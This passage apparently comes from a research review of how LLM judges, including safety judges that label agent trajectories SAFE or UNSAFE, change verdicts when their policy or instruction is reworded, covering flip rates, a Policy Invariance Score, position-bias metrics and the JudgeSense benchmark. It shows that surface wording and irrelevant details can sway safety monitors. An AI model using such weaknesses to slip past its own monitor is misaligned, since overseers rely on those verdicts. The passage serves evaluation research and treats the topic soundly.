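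They also wrote "near-equivalent" versions that changed the meaning slightly, either by weakening "must" to "should" or by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct. The annotators judged that only 30% of these preserved all six dimensions, so they were not approving everything.

The contrasting comparison used a strict and a lenient policy that covered the same six categories. The strict policy contained phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and an instruction to answer UNSAFE when in doubt. The lenient policy contained phrases such as "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and an instruction to lean towards SAFE in borderline cases. If a judge follows its policy, replacing the strict version with the lenient one should change some verdicts from UNSAFE to SAFE and almost none from SAFE to UNSAFE.

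The main trajectories came from two benchmarks, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. ASSEBench gives each trajectory one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and sampled 150 of each. R-Judge has only one label per trajectory, so they could not classify its cases this way.

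GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash gave a usable baseline on 245 of 300. GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable model added later, judged 200.

Each judge also received the unchanged prompt three times at temperature zero. The share of disagreements between these identical runs, which the researchers call jitter, is the opposite of repeat agreement. Subtracting it gives the excess flip rate:

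$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P(\text{verdicts differ after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdicts differ between identical runs})$$

The rewrites had little effect on GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts. It reversed 7 to 9% of them after each kind of rewrite, but its verdicts also differed 6.8% of the time on identical prompts. Without the correction for this, it would have looked like the least stable judge.

### Equivalent rewrites and real changes of policy

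The table shows each judge's baseline disagreement and the excess flips for each certified rewrite. The last column shows the uncorrected share of verdicts that changed between the strict and lenient policies.

| Judge | Baseline | Syntax | Vocabulary | Exception placement | All three pooled | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
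| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The study's headline figure is that equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above the baseline. This was DeepSeek's result when exceptions were moved to the front (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 14.6%). Gemini's result for syntax changes was higher, at 10.4%, but it fell to 2.1% when the researchers collected the data again, possibly because the provider had updated the model. DeepSeek's result was similar the second time, at 9.5%.

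GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips. This is the most encouraging result in the study, although one model isn't enough evidence that more capable judges are generally more stable.

Changing from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32 to 71% of verdicts. All but one of the 516 flips across the five judges went from UNSAFE to SAFE, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content.

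Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their broad conclusion that judges respond to real changes and empty rewrites "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. Even for Gemini, the judge most affected by rewrites, the change of policy flipped more than four times as many verdicts as the rewrites did. But small changes of meaning affected the judges no more than changes of form. The near-equivalent rewrites, which changed the meaning only a little, had excess flip rates from −2.5% to 9.7%, much the same as the certified rewrites.

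The strict-to-lenient result also calls for caution because the four main judges flipped between 30% and 68% of their verdicts on clear cases, which people had labeled the same way under both of the benchmark's standards. Some of these flips may be correct, since the study's policies differ from those standards. But the direction of the flips doesn't show that they are correct, because a judge that called everything UNSAFE under the strict policy and SAFE under the lenient one would also have a perfect record for direction.

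Equivalent rewrites also affected clear cases, with an excess of 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. The first three judges had similar rates on ambiguous cases, at 3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%. These results fit poorly with the idea that wording adds a constant offset, which would reverse only close decisions. Either many cases that are clear to people are close for the judges, or a rewrite does more than add a constant.

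In one clear case, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material, and both human labels were SAFE. DeepSeek answered SAFE in all three baseline runs and after the change in syntax, but it answered UNSAFE, citing a lack of authorisation, after the change in vocabulary and after the change in exception placement. Weng and colleagues suggest that surface cues in the policy determine which interpretation a judge applies. That would fit DeepSeek's explanations, but the study didn't test it.

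Two further experiments tested how far the results generalise. On 150 trajectories from a third benchmark, ATBench, the pooled excess ranged from −0.9% to 3.0%. With a second policy, built on ASSEBench's own categories, it ranged from 0.5% to 6.1%. Of the four main judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive under the first policy but the most sensitive under the second, so a judge that is stable with one policy may be unstable with another.

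### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, where 1 is perfect:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - 5\left[0.4\,\Delta^{+} + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\right]\right)$$

$\Delta^{+}$ is the pooled excess flip rate for certified rewrites, with negative values set to zero. $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that went in the expected direction. $U$ is the share of all flips produced by the rewrites that were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear cases after a certified rewrite.

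For the four main judges, $U$ ranged from 18% to 43%. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds, because rewrites that move an exception to the front might emphasise an obligation. Without those rewrites, the range was 15% to 34%.

GPT-5.6-sol had a $U$ of 31% despite showing no excess flips. This is possible because $U$ counts every flip, including those that would have happened if the judge had received the same prompt again. A judge that sometimes disagrees with itself at random will always flip on a few clear cases, and $U$ counts those flips as unreasonable even if the rewrite did not cause them.

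The mix of clear and ambiguous cases affects $U$, so comparing judges tested on different mixes is misleading. In the samples of 200, the ASSEBench part had 100 clear cases and 50 ambiguous ones, and three of the five kinds of rewrite were certified. If flips fell at random across cases and rewrites, two thirds of them would be on clear cases and three fifths of those would follow a certified rewrite, giving a $U$ of 40%, compared with the 31% observed for GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.4-mini's sample had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so random flips would give a $U$ of 30%, compared with the 18% observed. Of the five judges, only DeepSeek had a higher $U$ than random flips would give.

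This matters because $U$ dominates the score. The next table applies the formula to show how much each component takes away from 1.

| Judge | Equivalent rewrites | Direction | Unreasonable flips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
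| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The equivalent rewrites have the largest nominal weight, 0.4, but unreasonable flips account for about three quarters or more of every deduction in the table. Gemini also returned many answers that the researchers' software could not read. Counting them all as flips lowers its score to 0.03, and the study's claim of a more than twentyfold spread between judges depends on that worst case.

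The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own view of how serious each failure is. They recalculated the ranking of the four main judges with 2,000 random sets of weights. GPT-5.4-mini came first with almost every set, so its top position doesn't depend much on the weights. This test can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

A more revealing test removes $U$ and divides the weight equally between the other two components. GPT-5.6-sol then scores 1.00, and every judge reaches at least 0.8, the level the researchers label "Robust", if Gemini's unreadable answers are excluded. The multiplier of 5 is also a choice, which the researchers made so that the worst result would land near zero. With a multiplier of 2 and the original weights, GPT-5.6-sol would move from "Fragile" to "Robust".

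The ranking also changes with the policy. DeepSeek had the lowest score in the table, 0.28, but under the second policy it scored 0.66, the highest of the three judges that gave no unreadable answers. Someone choosing a judge would learn more from the excess flip rate and its confidence interval, measured with the policy they intend to use, than from the combined score. Weng and colleagues recommend reporting the components separately, along with the model version, the settings and the number of unreadable answers.

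### Can two wordings be equivalent?

A sceptic could object that no two wordings mean exactly the same thing, so any change in verdict might be a correct response to a difference in meaning. The study's examples give this some support. "Private information" and "confidential data" overlap, but a company's price list can be confidential without being private. "Consent" suggests agreement by the person concerned, but a manager could give "authorization". The rewrite that moves the exception calls authorised sharing "acceptable", which the original clause only implies.

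The objection would excuse any verdict if taken to its limit, because someone could always find a nuance to explain it. For practical purposes, two wordings are equivalent if competent readers would reach the same verdicts with either. By this standard, the change from active to passive voice is the hardest of the three rewrites to fault. Its effect was clearly above zero for Claude Haiku and Gemini in the main data, but only about 2% for each in the repeat. For DeepSeek, neither this change nor the change in vocabulary had an effect distinguishable from zero, so the evidence of bias comes from exception placement.

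Weng and colleagues defend that rewrite by arguing that the order of clauses implies no priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy. This is a reasonable rule for a judge, but the study did not examine whether human readers would follow it equally well.

Certification can rule out obvious failures, such as a weaker obligation or a missing exception, without relying on the judges under test. But the annotators compared the policies side by side and did not use each version to judge the trajectories. They may also have missed some differences. The researchers designed every near-equivalent rewrite to change the meaning, yet 30% of these rewrites passed on all six dimensions. Either those rewrites did not change the meaning or all three annotators missed the change.

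A stronger test would divide human raters into groups and have each group judge the same cases using a different version of the instructions. If raters with different versions disagreed no more often than raters with the same version, that would be good reason to treat the versions as equivalent for those cases. This would take more work than comparing the versions side by side, particularly for long policies. A benchmark score can't replace this test, because Ding, Pang and colleagues found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) that rubric edits can preserve the score while lowering agreement in another domain.

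Another way to avoid the objection is to leave every rule unchanged and add irrelevant details. Weng and colleagues added details such as a version number and a review date to the policy. Across the four main judges, 43 of 800 judgments flipped, 35 of them from SAFE to UNSAFE. Chance alone would tend to produce about as many flips in each direction. The annotators did not certify these versions, and a reader might conceivably take the formal notes as a sign of strictness, but it is hard to see how a version number could make an agent's conduct less safe.

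The excess flip rate doesn't measure the direction of flips, so DeepSeek's 9.1% for exception placement could come from flips mostly towards one verdict or from a mix of flips in both directions.

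## Measuring whether an instruction favours one answer

For pairwise judgments there is a cheap way to measure which answer a wording helps, and it needs no human ratings.

### The decision rate and the fairness score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect a few hundred pairs of texts like those the judge will see in use. Nobody has to know which text in a pair is better.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which text becomes A. Keep the same assignment for every instruction.
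3. Run each instruction on all the pairs, leaving the rest of the prompt and the model's settings unchanged.
4. For each instruction, divide the number of A verdicts by the number of pairs.

The result is the decision rate. Zhou and colleagues, in their 2024 study of judges, write it as

$$p_{I,A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,p(A \mid x_i, I) > p(B \mid x_i, I)\,\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and the bracket counts 1 if the judge prefers A on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise.

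The coin toss makes the decision rate interpretable. A judge that responds only to the texts prefers one text in each pair, and the coin toss assigns the letter A to that text half the time. The judge's expected decision rate is therefore 50%, even if its preferences are poor. A rate far from 50% means that something other than the texts is affecting the verdicts.

The rate at which a judge picks answer A can reflect a preference for the letter A or for the first position, as well as the wording of the instruction. The letter and position stay the same when the instruction changes, so a difference in the rate between two instructions must come from the wording or from chance.

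Zhou and colleagues turn the rate into a fairness score:

$$\text{fair}(I) = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left|\frac{1}{J} - p_{I,j}\right|$$

Here $J$ is the number of allowed answers and $p_{I,j}$ is the share of pairs that receive answer $j$. With two answers, the score is the negative of the distance between the decision rate and 0.5. It ranges from 0 for an even split to −0.5 for a judge that always gives the same letter.

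### A worked example

Suppose a judge picks A on 130 of 200 pairs. Its decision rate is 65% and its fairness score is −0.15.

For a judge with no bias, the number of A verdicts would vary like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses. The standard error of the rate is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. The observed rate is more than four standard errors above 50%, which an unbiased judge would produce less than once in 10,000 trials. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 72%.

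Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. With 29 questions, as in Yagubyan's study, the standard error is 9.3 percentage points, so GPT-4o-mini's rate of 72% differed significantly from 50% (p = 0.024) but GPT-4.1-mini's 59% did not (p = 0.458). A study would need nearly 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%.

Now suppose a second instruction leads to 110 A verdicts on the same pairs. Comparing 65% with 55% as if they came from separate samples would waste information. It is better to look at the pairs on which the verdict changed. If 30 changed from A to B and 10 from B to A, the question is whether 40 changes would split so unevenly by luck. An even split would be 20 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so 30 is more than three standard deviations out. The second wording really does favour A less. (Some of the 40 changes may be noise that repeating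 the first prompt would also produce, which needs its own correction.)

These calculations treat the pairs as independent. Zhou and colleagues used 2,400 comparisons per instruction for one set of news summaries, which would give a standard error of one point if they were independent, but the comparisons came from ten articles. If a judge reacts oddly to one article, that affects 240 comparisons. A few hundred pairs from a few hundred sources are therefore more informative than the same number of pairs from a few sources.

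### The 2024 sensitivity study

To see how the decision rate relates to a judge's quality, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase one instruction many times and used Llama-3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as the judge. In their published paraphrasing prompt, they asked for "diverse and creative" wording and required only the name of the criterion to stay the same. They report no human check that the paraphrases were equivalent, so some might fail the tests that Weng and colleagues' annotators applied.

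For each paraphrase, they calculated the decision rate and the judge's agreement with humans. To measure agreement, they turned the judge's pairwise verdicts into a ranking of the texts and calculated its Spearman correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Human agreement varied widely between the paraphrases. When the researchers plotted it against the decision rate, the points lay close to an upside-down parabola with its peak near 0.5. Instructions that led to a more lopsided split, in either direction, produced worse rankings.

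Hand-written instructions were often far from the peak. The fluency instruction had a rate of about 92%. The four others whose scores the paper lists ranged from −0.217 for informativeness to −0.363 for relevance, which means the judge gave the same letter on 72% to 86% of pairs.

They also compared the fairness score with other quantities that need no human labels. Neither the judge's average confidence nor its confidence when "N/A" replaced the input predicted human agreement well. The average log-odds of A over B did better, but the fairness score did best. This fits the earlier offset model, where an offset of 0.8 reverses many verdicts if most pairs are close and few if most are lopsided. The average log-odds measures the offset's size, while the decision rate reflects how many verdicts it reverses.

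### How much of the curve is arithmetic

Part of this relationship would hold for any judge. Take the 200 pairs again and suppose the better text is A in exactly 100 of them. A judge that picks A 130 times must be wrong on at least 30 pairs, so it cannot be right on more than 85%. In general, if the better text is A half the time,

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \left|\,p_{I,A} - 0.5\,\right|$$

A judge that picks one answer 80% of the time can be at most 70% accurate, and one that picks it 92% of the time can be at most 58% accurate. An instruction that produces a very lopsided split therefore limits accuracy, whatever caused the split. These ceilings assume that the better text is labelled A exactly half the time. Random assignment only approximates this, so in a sample of 200 the ceiling can be off by a few points.

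Many judges fall well below the ceiling on how good a judge can be. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) reports how often several models chose the better answer when it came first and when it came second. If the models always chose one of the two answers, these figures give the decision rate and the overall accuracy.

| Judge and benchmark | Right when better text is first | Right when better text is second | Picks first text | Accuracy | Ceiling |
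|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 74.0% | 30.0% | 72.0% | 52.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench | 70.1% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training to reduce bias, UltraFeedback | 48.9% | 49.2% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 99.8% |

Llama's bias towards the first text means its error rate on RewardBench must be at least 22%. Its actual error rate is 48%, so it could barely tell which answer was better.

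The ceiling is a straight line on each side of 0.5, whereas Zhou and colleagues found a curve. The offset model can produce one. Suppose true differences in quality follow a normal distribution, and the judge perceives each difference with an independent normal error of the same spread. Without an offset, this judge is right on 75% of pairs. If an instruction adds the same offset to every pair, the accuracy becomes

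$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75 - \left(p_{I,A} - 0.5\right)^2$$

which is exactly a parabola with its peak at 0.5. Accuracy is about 73% at a decision rate of 65%, and 66% at a rate of 80%. If the judge's errors are larger or smaller, the curve is no longer an exact parabola, but the peak stays in the same place.

So we would expect a near-quadratic curve if the paraphrases differed mainly in how far they pushed the judge towards a letter. The study does show that paraphrasing changed the decision rate a lot, and that other differences between the paraphrases didn't hide the pattern. But the curve is weaker evidence for a special link between fairness and good judgment than it looks, because anything that made the judge consistently favour one letter would produce it, even if it had nothing to do with spurious correlations.

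Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation of rankings, but accuracy on pairs only loosely predicts that correlation. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all agreed with the human choice on 60% of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. The final ranking was worse when more of the errors fell on pairs far apart in quality. A constant offset reverses close pairs first, so it should damage a ranking less than the same number of errors on clear cases would.

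### When an even split misleads

A coin toss has a decision rate of 50%. The last row of the table is close to a real example. After training designed to reduce its bias, Llama-3.1-8B split its UltraFeedback verdicts almost evenly, so its fairness score would be nearly perfect, but it was right about half the time. The bound allows this because it rules out high accuracy only when the split is lopsided.

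Opposite biases can also cancel out when results are pooled. Brocai and Becker gave six judges pairs of school reading passages and pairs of student essays, and showed every pair in both orders. On the passages, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 80% of pairs. For the rest it nearly always chose whichever text came first, so it chose the first text about 59% of the time overall. On the essays it chose the first text only about 37% of the time. Pooling the two sets in equal numbers would give a rate of about 48%, which would make the judge look balanced. It makes sense to calculate the rate separately for each kind of material, and for any other feature that might matter, such as whether A is the longer text.

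Both GPT models and both Ministral models in the study switched from favouring the first text to favouring the second when the material changed. Reusing a decision rate that someone else measured on a different task is therefore risky, because even the direction of the bias may be wrong.

An even split is the right target only if answers are assigned to A and B at random. Suppose a developer always puts the new model's answer under A, and it really is better in 70% of pairs. A perfect judge would then choose A in 70% of pairs, and picking the instruction with a decision rate closest to 50% would mean picking a worse one.

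The withdrawn first version of *JudgeSense* showed the correct answer first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always answered A looked perfect. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out that the data Ye and colleagues built for their catalogue of biases also always shows the better response first. Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the responses before using the data.

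The fairness score is also misleading when the judge may declare a tie. Zhou and colleagues say that their score extends to any number of answers, with a uniform split as the target. For A, B and "tie", that target is a third each. But random assignment only means that A and B should be equally common. The right share of ties depends on how many pairs are really tied. A judge that answers A on 45% of pairs, B on 45% and "tie" on 10% favours neither A nor B, yet it scores −0.16, slightly worse than the judge in the worked example. Leaving out the ties and comparing A with B solves the problem.

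There is no such fix for judges that label single texts, because researchers can't randomly assign whether a reply is safe or unsafe. An even split between the two labels therefore has no special meaning. If a certified rewording changes the share of "unsafe" verdicts, that still shows that the wording pushes the judge towards one label, but not which of the two shares is closer to the truth.

### Testing with identical texts

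Another way to check whether an instruction favours one answer is to give the judge the same text as both answers and allow a tie. Any verdict other than a tie is then an unjustified preference. This avoids having to ask whether the pairs are balanced, but the method has other problems.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran this test on several judges. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 duplicates of ordinary text, but given two empty texts, it named a winner all 40 times. Testing with blank inputs would therefore have suggested a strong bias, while ordinary duplicates would have suggested none. Neither result would have predicted how the judge handled texts that were worded differently but equally good, where it chose the same position in both orders on 58 of 60 pairs. Identical texts are easy to recognise, and recognising them may bypass whatever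 makes the judge favour one position when the texts differ, so the decision rate on realistic pairs is the safer measure.

The study also shows that an instruction can pass a test for bias and still make the judge worse. Under a neutral criterion, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 attempts, and it picked the better of two different answers 82.4% of the time. Under a stricter criterion, it again never preferred one of two identical answers, but it picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time. Usami and colleagues counted ties as failures. In an earlier experiment with the same model, a stricter prompt had turned correct choices into ties, so much of the drop here may also come from the judge declaring more ties.

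### What remained after order averaging

If the lean towards a letter were the main reason paraphrases disagree, order averaging should remove most of the disagreement. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to Llama-3 8B's coherence judgments, the worst results improved, but agreement with humans still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on the paraphrase.

The spread that remained after the lean toward one answer was removed was about as large as the improvement that Zhou and colleagues credit to balance. Without averaging, the same judge scored 0.24 on coherence with the hand-written instruction and 0.40 with a balanced paraphrase found by a search.

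They also report that the remaining points followed a similar curve, with the best agreement near an even split, and they take this as further support for their finding. It is hard to see how it supports the finding, because after order averaging a preference for a letter can no longer affect the verdict. If the decision rate still differs from 0.5, the answers the judge preferred must have been under A more or less than half the time, either by chance or because the assignment wasn't fully random.

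For instance, if the longer summary were under A in 60% of the pairs, a paraphrase that made the judge favour length would raise the decision rate and might also lower human agreement. The averaged results would then form a curve unrelated to the letters. This is only one possibility, but some explanation of this kind is needed, and it would concern what the judge values in the texts.

The evidence that preference bias accounts for most prompt sensitivity is mixed. Before averaging, the judge's lean towards one letter predicts human agreement well across these paraphrases, and the arithmetic gives good reason to think that the lean causes some of the loss in agreement. After averaging, much sensitivity remains that letter bias cannot explain. Calling preference bias the main cause therefore looks too strong for the one judge and one quality the researchers checked.

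Two paraphrases at the same point on the curve can still disagree on many individual pairs, so even the close fit before averaging is better evidence about agreement than about sensitivity. Measuring how much of the disagreement between paraphrases comes from a lean toward one answer would require comparing them pair by pair, before and after averaging.

### Newer judges

Llama-3 8B is a small model from 2024. Mistral 7B, the other judge that Zhou and colleagues used elsewhere in their study, is about the same size and dates from 2023. The experiment tested one judge with many paraphrases of one instruction, and no later work seems to have repeated it on current models. Several studies from 2026 are relevant to parts of it.

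The best reason to expect a weaker effect today is that strong judges favour one position less. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the two answers than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. Even if all 6 changes favoured the same position, the decision rate would be only 3 percentage points from 50%. On the parabola above, a bias of that size reduces accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an instruction that removed it would barely improve accuracy.

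However, all of these judges received a single instruction, which told them to ignore the order of the answers, and they explained their choice before giving it. The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. All eight had a position bias, and swapping the answers changed 24% of verdicts for the worst one. In the 2024 study, Llama-3 8B also gave its verdicts directly as letter probabilities. Lukassen and colleagues say their design can't establish whether the lack of a written explanation is responsible for the bias.

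Position bias also persists in some ordinary language models. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that frontier models judging code had a gap of 8–24% between overall accuracy and a measure that accounts for the order of the answers. The gap was 10–45% for models fine-tuned as judges.

Brocai and Becker come closest to testing the link between skew and agreement on newer models. Across their six judges and two sets of texts, a judge's tendency to favour the first text correlated at only 0.126 with how well its ranking matched the human one, which is indistinguishable from zero. But that calculation treats favouring the first text and favouring the second as opposite ends of a scale, so it could not detect whether agreement peaks when a judge favours neither. Using each decision rate's distance from 50% instead gives a correlation of about −0.3. The 2024 study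 would predict a negative correlation, but with 12 data points this one could easily be chance.

A judge's lean towards one position may matter little to a ranking if every pair appears in both orders. On the reading passages, one of their judges, Gemma-3-4B, chose the first text about 89% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 52% of the time. Their rankings matched the human one almost equally well, with correlations of 0.676 and 0.691. Gemma's verdicts on close pairs cancelled out when the order changed, and its verdicts on clear pairs were enough to rank the texts. With only one order per pair, the bound would have capped Gemma's accuracy at 61%.

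Those results compare different judges, but the hypothesis is about different wordings. Some recent evidence on wording comes from judges that give scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measured how strongly judges favoured score options because of their place in the list, and repeated the measurement with six versions of the prompt. Presenting the options as prose raised the average bias to 1.21 times its original size. Adding two worked reference points lowered it to 0.66 times, and telling the judge to ignore the order left it at 0.99 times.

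## Separating wording from chance and candidate order

Comparing two wordings of an instruction requires measuring how often the judge changes its verdict when it receives the same instruction twice. Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 40 of 200 pairs when someone rewords its instruction. If repeating the original instruction would have changed 35 verdicts, the new wording explains few of the 40, but it explains all of them if the judge would have repeated every verdict. The comparison also needs to control for the order of the texts, because a new wording can change which text the judge prefers or only which letter, A or B, it tends to choose.

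### The repeat baseline

Weng and colleagues subtracted a baseline of this kind in their study of safety policies. *JudgeSense* does the same for ordinary evaluation tasks, with 25 judges from eight developers. Its 880 items come from four collections that people had already labelled.

| Task | What the judge decides | Allowed answers | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | YES or NO | 250 | TruthfulQA |
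| Coherence | How well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 250 | SummEval |
| Relevance | Which of two passages is more relevant to a query about COVID-19 | A or B | 250 | TREC-COVID |
| Preference | Which of two chatbot answers is better | A or B | 130 | MT-Bench |

Each item goes to the judge four times, twice under one instruction and twice under another that is meant to ask for the same thing in different words. Agreement across wordings is the share of items that receive the same verdict under both instructions. Repeat agreement is the same share for two identical prompts. The measure is the difference between the two:

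$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{repeat agreement}$$

A negative value means that rewording reduces agreement more than chance does. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% when the wording changed, a difference of −0.206.

The measure doesn't use the human labels, so a consistently wrong judge gets a perfect result. A judge that answered YES to everything would too, although none of the 25 came close.

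### Losses on the four tasks

The researchers averaged the losses over all judges whose repeat agreement on a task was at least 0.90. After seeing the first judge's results but before the pooled analysis, they declared that a loss below 0.02 would not matter in practice.

| Task | Judges | Developers | Average loss | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 6 | 0.181 | Yes |
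| Factuality | 24 | 8 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 7 | 0.045 | No, narrowly |
| Relevance | 24 | 8 | 0.034 | No |

All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, and most gave almost identical verdicts when the same prompt was repeated. For a judge whose verdicts never change on repetition, the loss is the share of items whose verdict depends on the wording. The average losses therefore mean that the verdict depended on the wording for roughly 18 in 100 summaries and 6 in 100 factual statements.

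The last column depends on how the analysis treats related models. Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, which probably share much of their training data and methods. If they all respond to a phrase in the same way, their agreement is closer to one observation than to seven. All four losses were clearly above 0.02 when the researchers treated every judge as independent. Grouping the judges by developer made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and only the losses on coherence and factuality stayed clearly above 0.02. This doesn't show that the other two losses are negligible. On relevance, 13 of the 24 judges had too little data to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they showed.

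Testing against 0.02 is also more informative than testing against zero. Two prompts that produce even slightly different probabilities have a true loss above zero, so a large enough study would always detect that loss.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale. A very small shift can change a judge's answer when it is near the boundary between two scores, and the scale has four such boundaries, compared with one for a YES or NO question. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, or from three times the loss on factuality to about 1.3 times. This control is approximate because a different dividing line would have removed a different amount. The relevant figure for anyone using five-point scores is still 0.181.

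The same reasoning makes the smaller losses less reassuring. If a new wording lowers the probability of YES from 95% to 55%, a judge at temperature zero still answers YES and the loss is zero. A small loss on a task with two answers may mean that the judge is stable, or only that its probabilities shifted without changing many of its answers.

The loss of agreement varied widely between judges. On coherence, it was 0.332 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Size did not explain the differences among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 32B model lost at least as much agreement as the 14B model on factuality, and more on relevance. The judges were mostly small and medium models, with none from OpenAI, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest judges now available.

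### When low repeat agreement hides an effect

A loss near zero can mean that a judge is consistent across wordings, or that it is just as inconsistent when the prompt stays the same. On coherence, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with itself 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time on identical prompts, a loss of 0.002. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with itself 66.8% of the time across wordings and 100% of the time on identical prompts, a loss of 0.332.

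When the instructions were reworded, DeepSeek gave a different score to 37% of summaries and Llama to 33%. DeepSeek's scores were already so inconsistent that rewording could reduce their agreement only slightly, so the loss alone would suggest that wording hardly affects DeepSeek.

This is why the researchers set a minimum of 0.90 for repeat agreement, which excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. They chose it after a trial run in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the effect disappeared. The minimum also changes the results, because it selects on repeat agreement, one of the two numbers in the difference. Without it, the average loss would be 0.158 instead of 0.181 on coherence and 0.039 instead of 0.034 on relevance, but the pattern across tasks would stay the same.

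The way a judge runs can also change its repeat agreement. The researchers retested Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent, which sent items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. Repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and the loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, so the judge was less reliable but appeared less sensitive to wording. Results from calling a model directly may therefore not apply to the same model inside a larger system.

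A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee high repeat agreement either, since DeepSeek's 63% came at that setting. In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's average share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small variations in how the provider runs the model, although random changes in answer order may also contribute.

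### How far to trust the instruction pairs

The current version of *JudgeSense* replaces one that the researchers withdrew after review. Besides the reversed-polarity template and the fixed position of the correct answer, the first version had 75 hard-coded items that were wrongly described as coming from benchmarks. It tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally, and the researchers have retracted the claim.

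The reversed template produced almost the same rate of contradictions in every judge, which suggested a fault in the test, since different models would be unlikely to fail at such similar rates. The rebuilt version also had faults before its release. At one stage, the pair of instructions attached to a factual statement revealed whether the statement was true. At another, the same chatbot answer counted as right in one item and wrong in a second. The researchers found such errors by checking how well a simple rule could score without using the meaning of the texts.

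In the released version, all 880 items rely on just 40 pairs of instructions, ten for each task, and nobody has independently confirmed that the two instructions in a pair mean the same thing. An automated audit checked that both allow the same answers in the same direction, use vocabulary from the right task and are not near-duplicates. An earlier check with language models approved every pair, but those models had consulted the program that generated the pairs, so the researchers disregard the result. There is better evidence of equivalent meaning for the safety policies that Weng and colleagues certified with three annotators.

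The instructions are short and public, so a reader can judge them directly. One coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". Another begins "Score this text's coherence: 1 (incoherent) through 5 (very coherent)". Both name the same quality and use the same scale with the same endpoints, so it is hard to see why a careful person would give different scores. The preference instructions are less clearly equivalent, since a "stronger" response may not be quite the same as a "better" one.

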